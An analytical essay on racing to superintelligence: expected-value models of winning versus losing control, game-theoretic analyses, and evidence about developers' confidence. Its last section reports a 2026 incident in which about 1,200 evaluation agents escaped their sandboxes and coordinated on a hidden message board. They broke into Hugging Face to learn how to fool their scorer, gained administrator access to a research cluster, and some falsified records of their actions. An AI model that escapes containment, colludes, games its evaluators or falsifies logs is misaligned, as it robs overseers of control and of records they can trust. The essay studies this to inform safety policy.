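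Gan models how racing raises the risk of catastrophe. In his model, safety knowledge builds up each month and makes every later system less dangerous. A year of safety research at the usual level of effort cuts the later danger to about 36% of what it would have been. Three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. If a common rule slowed them all to the pace that was jointly best for them, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

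The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions Gan took from a published scenario, and he treats 75% as the upper end of a range. His results on what reduces the danger are more informative. If companies keep racing, making each one spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, instead of a twentieth, lowers the risk only from 75% to 53.6%. Cutting the share of computing power that goes to research from 50% to 25% delays the finish by only about four months, because the supply of chips keeps growing.

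The common rule also avoids the trade-off between the two plans. A company that slows down alone gives up some of its chance of winning, but if three equal companies slow down together, each still has a one-in-three chance. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a plan of this kind, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) also makes the risk depend on the plan. He estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and a 75% risk with almost no effort to prevent it. If a takeover is the only way to lose control, c is 93% in the first case and 25% in the second, for the same technology. These are one researcher's judgements, but they show that a figure for c means little without a stated plan.

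Going slower does not always help. In Gan's model, if a system is dangerous to run and researchers learn nothing from the extra time, a slower schedule exposes everyone to the danger for longer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe and then criticise another argument for speed. Safety researchers may need powerful models to study, because results from weak models may not carry over to strong ones, and powerful models may be able to do some of the safety research themselves. Slowing AI development would then slow safety research too. They reply that many of the dangers also call for new laws and political agreements, which faster AI development does little to speed up. This debate is about how steeply c falls as speed rises. If c hardly falls, the mixed plan in the table is not much of an exaggeration.

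### Spending a lead on safety

An actor could try to get the benefits of both plans by moving fast until it is well ahead and then slowing down. Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner recommended this to the United States in 2024. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he wrote that if the country had a healthy lead, it could "cash in" part of that lead to get safety right.

Suppose an actor has a 0.8 chance of getting ahead, then slows down enough to raise c to 0.8. If its lead has a 60% chance of surviving the delay, its actual p is 0.48, and the plan is worth 0.38 when only a controlled win counts. That is more than the 0.24 from going fast or slow throughout, but well below the 0.64 the plan would be worth if the lead were certain to survive. If the lead has less than a 37.5% chance of surviving, going fast or slow throughout is worth more.

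So the plan needs a long lead and a government or company willing to use it for safety work. The lead may not be long. In Greenblatt's Plan C, a leading company has between two and nine months for this work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI companies cannot yet stop well-resourced states from stealing their models, and a thief could close most of the gap at once. Overestimating one's lead is particularly harmful because it raises both numbers, since the actor thinks it is more likely to win and will have more time to make its system safe.

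Katzke and Futerman add that a nuclear-armed rival that was clearly losing might attack the leader's data centres before the leader could finish. The rival would be less likely to attack if it thought it could still win, but that would require a close race, which would leave the leader no time to spare for safety.

Rivals' reactions can also make the estimate of p too high. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which a company that cuts safety improves its chance of winning but encourages its competitors to do the same. The fast plan's p of 0.8 holds only if the rival doesn't speed up. If the rival does and the two are evenly matched again, p falls back to 0.5 while c stays at 0.3. The fast plan is then worth 0.15, less than the slow plan seemed to be worth at the start.

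An actor's position in the race may also affect how careful it is. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. If AI companies behave similarly, a company that wrongly believes it is ahead may take more care than one that knows the race is close. Its false confidence about p would then raise its true c. Overconfidence about winning may therefore not always make a race more dangerous, although a game with little at stake is weak evidence about companies.

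### Why a decisive win may be hard to control

Some connection between winning and control remains even under a slower plan. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system powerful enough to make winning decisive would also be hard to control. They accept, for the sake of argument, that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and ask what would have to be true for that to happen.

To give its owner a decisive advantage, the winner's ASI would have to be stronger than existing armed forces and every other advanced AI system at the time. If AI improved gradually, rivals with slightly weaker systems could keep up. So a decisive advantage suggests that AI capabilities would be growing extremely fast around the time someone builds ASI, perhaps because AI systems were improving themselves. Methods of control that worked on earlier systems might then fail on a vastly more capable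 one, with very little time to invent new ones. Losing control would also do more harm, since a system that can overwhelm the armies of great powers can overwhelm its owner. On this argument, the assumption that makes winning so valuable also lowers c and raises D.

An actor can overrate winning even if its averages are correct. Suppose it thinks two futures are equally likely. In one, progress is sudden, so a controlled win is worth 1 but c is only 0.3. In the other, progress is gradual, so c is 0.9 but a controlled win is worth only 0.2, because rivals stay close behind. A controlled win is worth 0.6 on average, and c also averages 0.6, so the actor multiplies them and values winning at 0.36. But winning is worth 0.30 in the first future and 0.18 in the second, an average of 0.24. The actor has overrated winning by half because multiplying the averages ignores that c is lower in the future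 where a controlled win is worth more.

A lead might instead become decisive through gradual progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that the winner might need to be many steps ahead of its rivals. The winner could then test its methods of control along the way. Katzke and Futerman consider this route less likely, because rivals would see what was coming in time to interfere, and advances would spread to other countries before anyone could pull far enough ahead. If they are right, gradual progress makes control easier but a decisive win less likely.

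Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control is more likely if ASI is decisive than if it is not, but they take no position on how likely it is. If sudden progress lowered c only from 99% to 95%, winning would still have positive expected value for any D below 19. The argument is strongest against people who defend racing by describing ASI as overwhelmingly powerful but estimate c from their experience with today's models.

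### Underrating control

An actor can also lose out by trusting its control too little. Suppose D is 2, p is 0.5 and c is really 0.9, so racing is worth 0.35. An actor that puts c at 0.6 will think racing is worth −0.10 and stay out. Overconfidence about winning would reinforce this mistake. If the same actor also put p at 0.8, it would think racing is worth −0.16.

The forgone gains could be large. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, grant that AGI that served human goals might greatly increase economic growth, cure diseases and counteract ageing, and that getting these benefits sooner would be better, other things being equal. The mistake is also plausible, given the evidence that people with a lot of control tend to underestimate how much they have.

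However, the two mistakes differ in how much an actor can lose. An actor that stays out because it underrates control can lose at most p × 1, the expected value of racing when control is certain. An actor that races because it overrates control can lose as much as p × D. With p at 0.5 and D at 10, these maximum losses are 0.5 and 5. An actor that waits may also be able to go ahead later, once it understands its systems better, whereas one that has lost control of an ASI may never get it back. But these are worst cases, and the expected losses also depend on how often each mistake happens. If actors in this example were ten times as likely to stay out when a win would be safe as to race when a win would certainly be catastrophic, the expected losses would be equal.

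## What changes if a rival will build it anyway

The calculations so far compared racing with a treaty, a pause or nothing at all. Many people who favour racing would reject those comparisons because they think that if one company or country holds back, another will build the system, and everyone will have to live with that builder's mistakes. In their view, stepping back gives up the chance of winning without removing the danger. An actor could accept this argument without overestimating its lead or its control over the system.

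*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes and disputes two versions of the argument. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that a safety treaty seemed "fanciful", because either side could easily break out of it and a few months' delay might leave the other behind for good. Hunter Ash wrote in 2026 that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because a country can build nuclear weapons without using them and retaliate if attacked. If ASI is as dangerous as people fear, Ash argued, building it amounts to firing it, and a country that waited would have nothing to retaliate with.

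### What stepping back achieves

An actor that concedes leaves the race to its rival. If the rival keeps control, the actor gets 0. If the rival loses control, the actor suffers D along with everyone else. Since the rival keeps control with probability r:

value of conceding = −(1 − r) × D

An actor that races may win, but it also faces the danger from the rival's system if it loses:

value of racing = p × (c − (1 − c) × D) − (1 − p) × (1 − r) × D

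Subtracting the first from the second leaves a simple expression:

advantage of racing = p × (c + (c − r) × D)

The c in the bracket is the winner's chance of a controlled win. The rest, (c − r) × D, is the harm avoided or added when the actor's system comes first instead of the rival's.

If D is 2 and p, c and r are all 0.5, racing is worth −0.75 and conceding is worth −1. Both options are bad, but an actor with accurate beliefs would race because conceding is worse. It would have turned down the same gamble if stepping back had made it safe.

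Mistaken beliefs can make the advantage look much larger.

| The actor's beliefs | p | c | r | Racing seems better by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Too confident of winning | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Too confident of everyone's control | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Too pessimistic about the rival's control | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Too confident of its own control | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
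| All three errors: p and c too high, r too low | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.44 |

The actor races in every row, so none of these errors changes its decision. Confidence in winning could not change it, because p multiplies the bracket without changing its sign. Confidence could matter if racing were expensive, since a small chance of winning might not justify the cost.

The belief that matters most is now a comparison: "we would be safer than they would". When c equals r, D drops out and the advantage is just p × c, however terrible the catastrophe. Conceding is better only if the rival is safer by a sufficient margin:

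r > c × (1 + 1/D)

| Harm from loss of control, D | With c at 50%, conceding is better if r is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | Never |
| 2 | 75% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 10 | 55% |
| 50 | 51% |

The worse the catastrophe, the smaller the difference in safety needed to change the decision. If D is 50 and c is 50%, an actor should race against a rival whose r is 50% but give way to one whose r is 52%. Nobody can measure c or r that precisely, so a slight bias in one's own favour could settle the decision.

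### "We would be safer than they would"

Tan derives the same extra term in his model of two states deciding when to deploy AGI and calls it the "saviour premium". For the actor that makes all three errors, the premium is (0.8 − 0.3) × 2 = 1.0. This is more than the 0.8 it expects from winning, so it would see racing mainly as a public service.

Tan thinks the leaders of several AI companies reason like this. He cites Dario Amodei's argument that Anthropic should stay at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, Elon Musk's founding of xAI to counter competitors he saw as misaligned, and Sam Altman's presentation of democratic, American-led AGI as a hedge against authoritarian versions. Outsiders can see that these claims contradict each other, as claims about winning do, because three companies cannot each be safer than the other two.

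It is unclear whether developers are prone to this overplacement about safety. People tend to overrate their own responsibility compared with others', but on hard tasks they tend to think they do worse than others.

An actor that believes it is safer than its rivals also responds differently to bad news. Tan doubts the common hope that a serious but survivable AI accident would frighten everyone into cooperating. If the accident raises an actor's estimate of D from 2 to 10, the advantage of racing stays at 0.25 for an actor with accurate beliefs, because D doesn't affect it. For an actor that makes all three errors, the advantage rises from 1.44 to 4.64, because letting a rival it considers less careful win now seems even worse.

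But Tan considers only the effect on D. A company might also learn from an accident that its own methods are poor. If its estimate of c fell from 0.8 to 0.3, the same as its estimate of r, the apparent advantage would fall to 0.24 whatever D was. So the effect of an accident depends partly on whose system failed and whether other companies think it could happen to them.

### Racing with accurate beliefs

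Formal models of AI races go back to *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety. A team's performance is its capability minus its safety, the team with the highest performance wins, and the winner's level of safety is its chance of avoiding disaster. A team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.5 performs at 0.4. A rival with capability 0.7 can beat it by cutting safety to 0.2, which gives a performance of 0.5 and an 80% chance of disaster. More teams, or more hostility between them, can make disaster more likely.

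The teams in this model may be unsure who is more capable, but they know how much risk they are taking. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that disaster can become more likely as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, traced that result to the extreme assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. They published a later version of the work as *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. When they let luck play a part, teams competed less after discovering they were far apart in capability, but cut corners after discovering they were close. The second effect outweighs the first only when small leads are very likely to decide the race.

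Correcting a company's false belief that it is far ahead may lead it to skimp on safety. Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If the loser's system can cause one too, winning does less to protect the world, and the saviour premium shrinks.

In other models, actors race even though they know they can expect a loss from racing. Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region". A state expects a loss if it deploys AGI first, but a larger one if its rival does. Waiting offers no protection in Tan's AI race, whereas in a nuclear standoff, he argues, a state that doesn't attack can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait.

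Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result for companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, the industry as a whole puts more into speed and less into safety. Above a critical number of companies, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, yet they all keep racing. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that they do so "because other firms are racing." A company would suffer from the catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

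The companies in this model understand the danger and race anyway. Executives who warn about AI, ask for regulation and spend billions building it may therefore be sincere, because common rules would let them slow down without losing ground. An outsider can't conclude that a company overrates its control just because it is racing.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) considers a contest in which everyone's technology is in use and the least restricted version determines the risk for all. A player with tighter restrictions than its rivals becomes weaker without making anyone safer, so it loosens its own to match theirs. Everyone ends up with the same restrictions, and how strict they can be depends only on the player most eager to win. If a small advantage is decisive enough, the players will be extremely reckless even if they fear catastrophe far more than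 they want victory.

The players in Polborn's model agree about the danger and differ only in how much they value winning. But a player that underrated the danger would also loosen its restrictions, even if it valued winning no more than the others, and rivals with accurate beliefs would have to follow. One company's illusion of control could then determine the level of risk for the whole industry, and correcting the beliefs of every company except the most deluded would achieve little.

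### When holding back can be stable

Game theorists distinguish two situations that can produce a race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers to race no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to stop if the other will stop, and to race if the other will race. An agreement can hold in a stag hunt without punishments if each side trusts the other to comply. Katzke and Futerman call the race to ASI a trust dilemma for much the same reason.

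*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates when the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. If loss of control is nine times as bad as winning is good, this happens once the risk exceeds 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. These figures match the earlier threshold of c = D / (1 + D), below which winning is not worth having. An actor whose c is below the threshold has no reason to build ASI if its rival has stopped. The post argues that most heads of the leading Western laboratories take the danger seriously enough for cooperation to make sense given their own beliefs.

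An illusion of control can hide this opportunity. With D at 2, the threshold is 67%. Two states that each have a 50% chance of keeping control are in a stag hunt, but if each believes its chance is 80%, they will act as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find a similar boundary in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two equally capable countries choose whether to speed up at the expense of safety, and if either does, both face the same expected harm. Suppose speeding up against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 80%. If winning is worth 1 more than coming second, the expected gain is 0.3. When the expected harm is below 0.3, each country speeds up whatever the other does. When it is higher, mutual caution is also stable, but each country will still speed up if it expects the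 other to.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same costs and benefits. If one country overestimated its control and put the cost at 0.2 when it was really 0.4, it would speed up regardless of what its rival did. The rival, seeing the cost correctly, would prefer mutual caution but would speed up in response. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also suggests that counting existential risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

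In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state's best choice depends heavily on what it expects its rival to do, because a state that pauses may still win safely. In the earlier example of two evenly matched states, pausing is the better response to a pausing rival if D is above about 1.6, but to a racing rival only if D is above about 8.9.

Between 1.6 and 8.9, two states that are both pausing would keep pausing, and two that are both racing would keep racing. With more technological uncertainty, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners does less to improve the chance of winning.

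Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work, but their formulas can accommodate them. Suppose a state thinks racing would carry a 5% risk of catastrophe for itself and 15% for its rival, when the true figure is 15% for both. Its chances of winning are unchanged. If the rival pauses, this state will keep racing unless D is above about 6.8, compared with 1.6 if it judged the risk correctly. If the rival races, it will never pause, however large D is, because it thinks that coming first makes the world safer.

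Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium becomes more likely as the perceived harm from losing control grows. As evidence that it is growing, they cite a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. Tan expects greater fear to leave the race unchanged or even speed it up. They disagree partly because a state that waits in Tan's model leaves the outcome to its rival, while in Roussel and colleagues' model it can still win safely. Even in the latter model, though, fear won't slow a state that thinks it is much safer than a rival that is already racing.

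### Why an engineer might join

A similar argument applies to individuals. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think ASI would probably kill everyone, whoever built it. On the book's website, *Making Sense of the Death Race* describes a hypothetical OpenAI researcher who recognises the danger. If the researcher resigned, OpenAI would probably destroy the world anyway, and if OpenAI closed, Google would. A researcher who stays gets a six- or seven-figure salary, interesting work, respect from important people and perhaps a share of great power if the company wins and everyone survives.

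These incentives can be strong even when the expected harm is large. Suppose one engineer's work adds one chance in 100,000 to the risk of human extinction. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected 80,000 deaths, but the engineer's own chance of dying rises by only one in 100,000. Economists estimate how much extra pay people want for small risks of death, and Polborn uses $10 million per life as an illustration. At that rate, $100 would compensate the engineer for the personal risk. An engineer who ignores most of the harm to other people could therefore take the job without any illusion of control.

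Musk said in June 2025 that he had been dragging his feet on AI and humanoid robots, then realised that it was happening with or without him and decided he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He also said the result would most likely be good, so his reason wasn't only that others would build it.

Yudkowsky and Soares think incentives explain only part of the behaviour. They put more weight on wishful thinking, a culture that has grown used to extreme risks, and people who repeat the arguments without quite believing them. They are also suspicious of the argument that China will build ASI if American companies don't. They write that OpenAI's founders did not give that reason at the start, and that anyone who sincerely believed both outcomes would be horrible would at least raise the idea of a treaty. Whether someone raises a treaty is a fair test of sincerity, but people can adopt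 a good argument late, and some company leaders have called for common rules.

### Would the rival really build it?

The claim that a rival will build ASI anyway is a prediction that can be wrong. During the Second World War, scientists on the Manhattan Project feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Some also worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans and end life on Earth. Emery and colleagues think uncertainty about Germany's progress partly explains why the United States pressed ahead. They cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear Germany would lose.

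Germany had given up on building an atomic bomb. According to Polborn, Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that this contributed to Hitler's decision to stop. Speer is a self-serving witness, and Germany had other reasons to stop, including the cost. But if he was right, doubts about control helped keep Germany out of the race while the Americans were racing against it.

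The risk of igniting the atmosphere would have been the same whoever built the bomb, so c equalled r. If Germany had been certain to go ahead, the size of the catastrophe should not have affected the American decision. Yet Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first thought that Nazi rule would be better than any chance of ending humanity. His view makes sense only if stopping the American project might have prevented the test.

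Compton later agreed to continue if the chance of catastrophe was no more than about three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the main uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. An early hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times its calculated force because its designers had misjudged one ingredient.

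The evidence about China today is mixed. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. Roussel and colleagues report an opposing case from the American Enterprise Institute, which noted that the head of Alibaba had announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. Alibaba's plan doesn't show what the Chinese government will allow, but it makes it hard to assume that China would stop if America did.

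A rival's decision may also depend on what the actor does. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state uses the technology only if it catches up with the leader. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when a company credibly commits to going slower, its competitors slow down too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that countries face a sharper trade-off between safety and speed if they think others are not taking comparable precautions.

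Even a rival that is certain to build ASI may do so more carefully if nobody is chasing it. In the original example, with D at 2 and p, c and r all 0.5, racing is worth −0.75. Conceding would be better if it gave the rival enough time to raise r above 0.625. The formula for the advantage of racing assumes that r is the same whether or not the actor races, so it overstates that advantage whenever pressure from the actor makes the rival less careful.

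### When correcting the illusion changes the decision

If the rival is certain to build ASI and would be no safer than the actor, correcting the actor's beliefs does not change whether it races. Racing still gives it an advantage, though a smaller one than it imagined. If the rival would be much safer, the correction can change that decision. With D at 2 and p at 0.5, an actor whose true c is 0.5 should concede to a rival whose r is 0.8, because racing is worse than conceding by 0.05. But if the actor believes that c is 0.8 and r is 0.3, it will race.

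Correcting the illusion matters more when the rival might stop. Suppose the rival may stop if the actor does, and a world in which neither side builds ASI is worth 0.1, slightly better than a safe defeat. The table below shows how likely the rival must be to stop before the actor prefers to hold back.

| The actor's beliefs | The actor holds back if the chance that the rival will too is at least |
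|---|---|
| Accurate | 23% |
| Too pessimistic about the rival's control | 30% |
| Too confident of winning | 36% |
| Too confident of its own control | 64% |
| Too confident of everyone's control | 80% |
| All three errors: p and c too high, r too low | 96% |

An actor with accurate beliefs will hold back even if there is a considerable chance that its rival won't, whereas an actor that makes all three errors will hold back only if it is nearly certain that its rival will too. Few treaties could provide that much certainty, so the second actor will probably race and say that it had no choice.

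In the table, believing that anyone could control ASI adds little to the advantage of racing against a rival that is certain to build it, because the rival's system seems safe too. But this belief more than triples the trust an actor needs before it will stop, because racing seems less dangerous.

Accurate beliefs would also change how much an actor wanted an agreement, even if it kept racing until it had one. In this example, an actor that sees the danger correctly values a reliable agreement that neither side will build ASI 0.85 more than racing, so it has good reason to accept inspectors in its data centres and make concessions on other issues. An actor that makes all three errors values the agreement only 0.06 more than racing and would see little reason to negotiate.

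## Whether AI developers and governments overrate their control

The actors in those examples were assumed to overrate their control. Showing that a real company or government does so requires a record of how much control it believed it had and an outcome showing that it had less.

An accident alone doesn't prove that a company overrated its control. If a company runs twenty risky tests and gives each a 95% chance of staying contained, it should expect about one breach, so one breach would fit its estimates. A breach is much stronger evidence of overconfidence when the company was nearly certain of containment. If the company put the chance of containment at 99.9% and a critic put it at 90%, the breach was 100 times as likely on the critic's estimate.

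The record of people's expectations should also date from before the outcome, because people who describe their expectations after an accident already know what happened. Friedman could show that security officials were overconfident because they had estimated the probability that each of tens of thousands of statements was true, and he could check those statements. No comparable record of AI companies' estimates about their own systems is public.

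Companies often publish goals for controlling AI. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI writes that powerful systems "must remain" subject to human control. A company could sincerely set that requirement while doubting that anyone can meet it. Its decisions can reveal more about what it believes. A company that restarts a dangerous test presumably thinks the test is safe enough, although it may have accepted a large risk because it badly wanted the results.

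### What developers say about the danger

The best-known figures are guesses at "p(doom)", usually the probability that humanity goes extinct this century. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have given estimates of about 10–25% in interviews. Shane Legg, chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind, gives a range of 5–50%. Other prominent researchers' estimates range from 0% (Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky), with Geoffrey Hinton at about 50%.

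*Thousands of AI authors on the future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Roussel and colleagues report that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but that 38% to 51% of the researchers in Grace's survey saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on a similar scale. Rendall and colleagues add that 40% saw at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

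AI has advanced a lot since 2023, so the same people might answer differently now. A newer survey by Severin Field, which Growiec and Prettner cite, found experts divided between seeing AI as a tool that people can control and seeing it as an agent that they can't. Part of the disagreement came from how familiar the experts were with the main ideas in AI safety.

Company leaders put the risk at 10–25%, well above the 5% from researchers in general. If the people who build AI were mostly those who think it controllable, the leaders' figures should be lower. But the leaders gave their figures in interviews, often in answer to somewhat different questions, and they may have other reasons to name a high figure, since calling a product dangerous also makes it sound powerful.

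### How someone can name a 20% risk and still overrate control

Growiec and Prettner observe that the same leaders have kept developing AI at full speed. As the models of racing showed, leaders can do this without being insincere or deluded. But leaders who acknowledge a substantial risk may still misjudge how much control they have.

AI developers and governments may simply underestimate the risk of losing control. A leader who puts that risk at 20% when it is really 60% believes that c, the chance of keeping control, is 0.8 when it is 0.4. This leader greatly overestimates c despite sounding worried.

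p(doom) is also a poor guide to c. Suppose a leader's p(doom) is 20%, but they think there is only a 50% chance that anyone will build ASI this century. If all the danger comes from ASI, the leader must think that building it would carry a 40% chance of catastrophe. Another leader might include deliberate misuse in the 20% and think the risk of losing control is much smaller.

Most important for a race, the figure covers everyone's AI. A leader might believe that their own company has an even chance of winning and would lose control 3% of the time, while a rival would lose control 37% of the time. The overall risk is then:

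0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 37% = 20%

This leader can warn the public about a one-in-five chance of disaster and still estimate their own c at 97%. Critch feared this kind of optimism about one's own systems. An interviewer who asks only about AI in general won't detect it.

The 20% estimate also doesn't show how much the leader credits the company's safeguards. By the measure used in the button-and-light experiments, control is the difference the safeguards make. A leader who thinks the safeguards cut the risk from 60% to 20%, when it would have been 25% without them, has an illusion of control even if the 20% is correct.

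### What the US government has said

Trump's best-known statements about AI concern winning and leading, but Rendall and colleagues also cite a September 2026 New York Times article headlined "Trump says a smart president is all that's needed to rein in A.I." That is a confident claim about control, but it could refer to control of the companies or of the systems. These differ because a president could have complete authority over a company whose engineers had lost control of its model.

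Policymakers may also have no belief about c. Rendall and colleagues expect many to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. An official who thinks ASI is impossible has no reason to ask whether anyone could control it, but might support the same policies as someone with a very high estimate of c.

### What OpenAI expected in July 2026

The clearest outcome so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products so it could measure the models' full abilities.

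Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the agents could install software from Artifactory, a shared package store. Artifactory could reach the internet, and agents found ways to make it send requests for them.

The evaluation group METR investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart used Artifactory as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to produce the flags but wrongly believed the automated scorer would check how they got them. They attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

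The main evidence of what OpenAI expected before the incident is two documents it published afterwards, on 26 August. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox, and that the agents escaped by combining previously unknown security flaws. It explains in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that its controls balanced security against usefulness, based on how it understood the threat at the time. Neither passage gives the probability OpenAI had assigned to an escape, but both documents also describe what its staff did as the warnings came in.

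| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left one another notes on Artifactory and used it to reach the internet | An internal team noticed some of this late in the month |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | Responders traced suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it was not required |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Security staff found the break-in, blocked the routes they knew about and restarted the tests |
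| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again, built a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Responded to an alert, stopped the test and discovered the link to Hugging Face |

The decision to restart on 7 July is the closest thing to a record of what anyone believed about control. OpenAI had just dealt with one break-in, and whoever approved the restart must have thought the repairs were good enough. Within about a day, agents were back on the internet. The repairs had closed the weaknesses OpenAI knew about, but the agents found others.

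Agents had already escaped in May and June, before the breach that followed the restart. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, it should have responded faster to some early signals. Together, these failures make it hard to believe that OpenAI had judged its sandbox correctly and was merely unlucky.

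### Ignorance or illusion?

The cause of the error is less clear. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for the response in early July did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. Some of their colleagues had seen parts of the board. An organisation can overrate its control because information doesn't reach its decision-makers, even if none of them exaggerates their own influence.

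Outsiders who had no influence over the agents also misjudged them. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she had wrong when she joined METR's investigation. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one had created several helpers, and that they wanted to steal answers. She had not expected over a thousand separate agents to form teams, or some of them to risk failing their own tasks to benefit the group. Because Cotra was not judging a sandbox of her own, her surprise suggests that OpenAI's mistake was partly about what the agents could and would do.

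Outsiders had given warnings, though. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, had concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start operating without humans knowing.

METR's investigation cannot settle what OpenAI's leaders believed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7–13 July. METR gives the formal starting date as 26 June, but nearly all the records it examined were from 7 July or later. Its remit excluded the earlier escapes during training and OpenAI's own handling of the incident. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's account, although METR says it knows of no important removals that it failed to mention.

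### Did OpenAI lose control?

OpenAI kept control in the sense that matters for a race, because it could still stop its agents. It ended the ExploitGym runs soon after it investigated the 19 July alert, and by 25 July it had halted all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

But an owner can stop its agents only after noticing what they are doing. The agents had been back on the internet for 11 days before that alert. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were the attackers when it contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

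OpenAI argues that its normal safeguards would have made a large difference. In later tests, the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on this test. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

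This claim about what the safeguards add is a serious point in OpenAI's favour, because OpenAI has compared the models' behaviour with and without some of them. However, OpenAI improved its monitoring while investigating and already knew what to look for. The next group of agents may behave differently.

Even a hundredfold improvement may not be enough at this scale. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose there were 20,000, each with a one in 100 chance of finding a way out. If safeguards cut that to one in 10,000, and the agents acted independently, there would still be an 86% chance that at least one escaped:

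1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000 = 0.86

One agent that escapes can also tell the others how, as happened in July.

Some AI agents have tried to falsify the records of their own actions, which is a sign of weak control, but OpenAI and METR describe these attempts differently. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the records that its scorers and monitors see. METR found successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, where an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. The accounts could both be true if they refer to different records. METR describes all the falsifications it saw as small in scale. Still, a company that relies on such records to judge its control needs to know that they are accurate.

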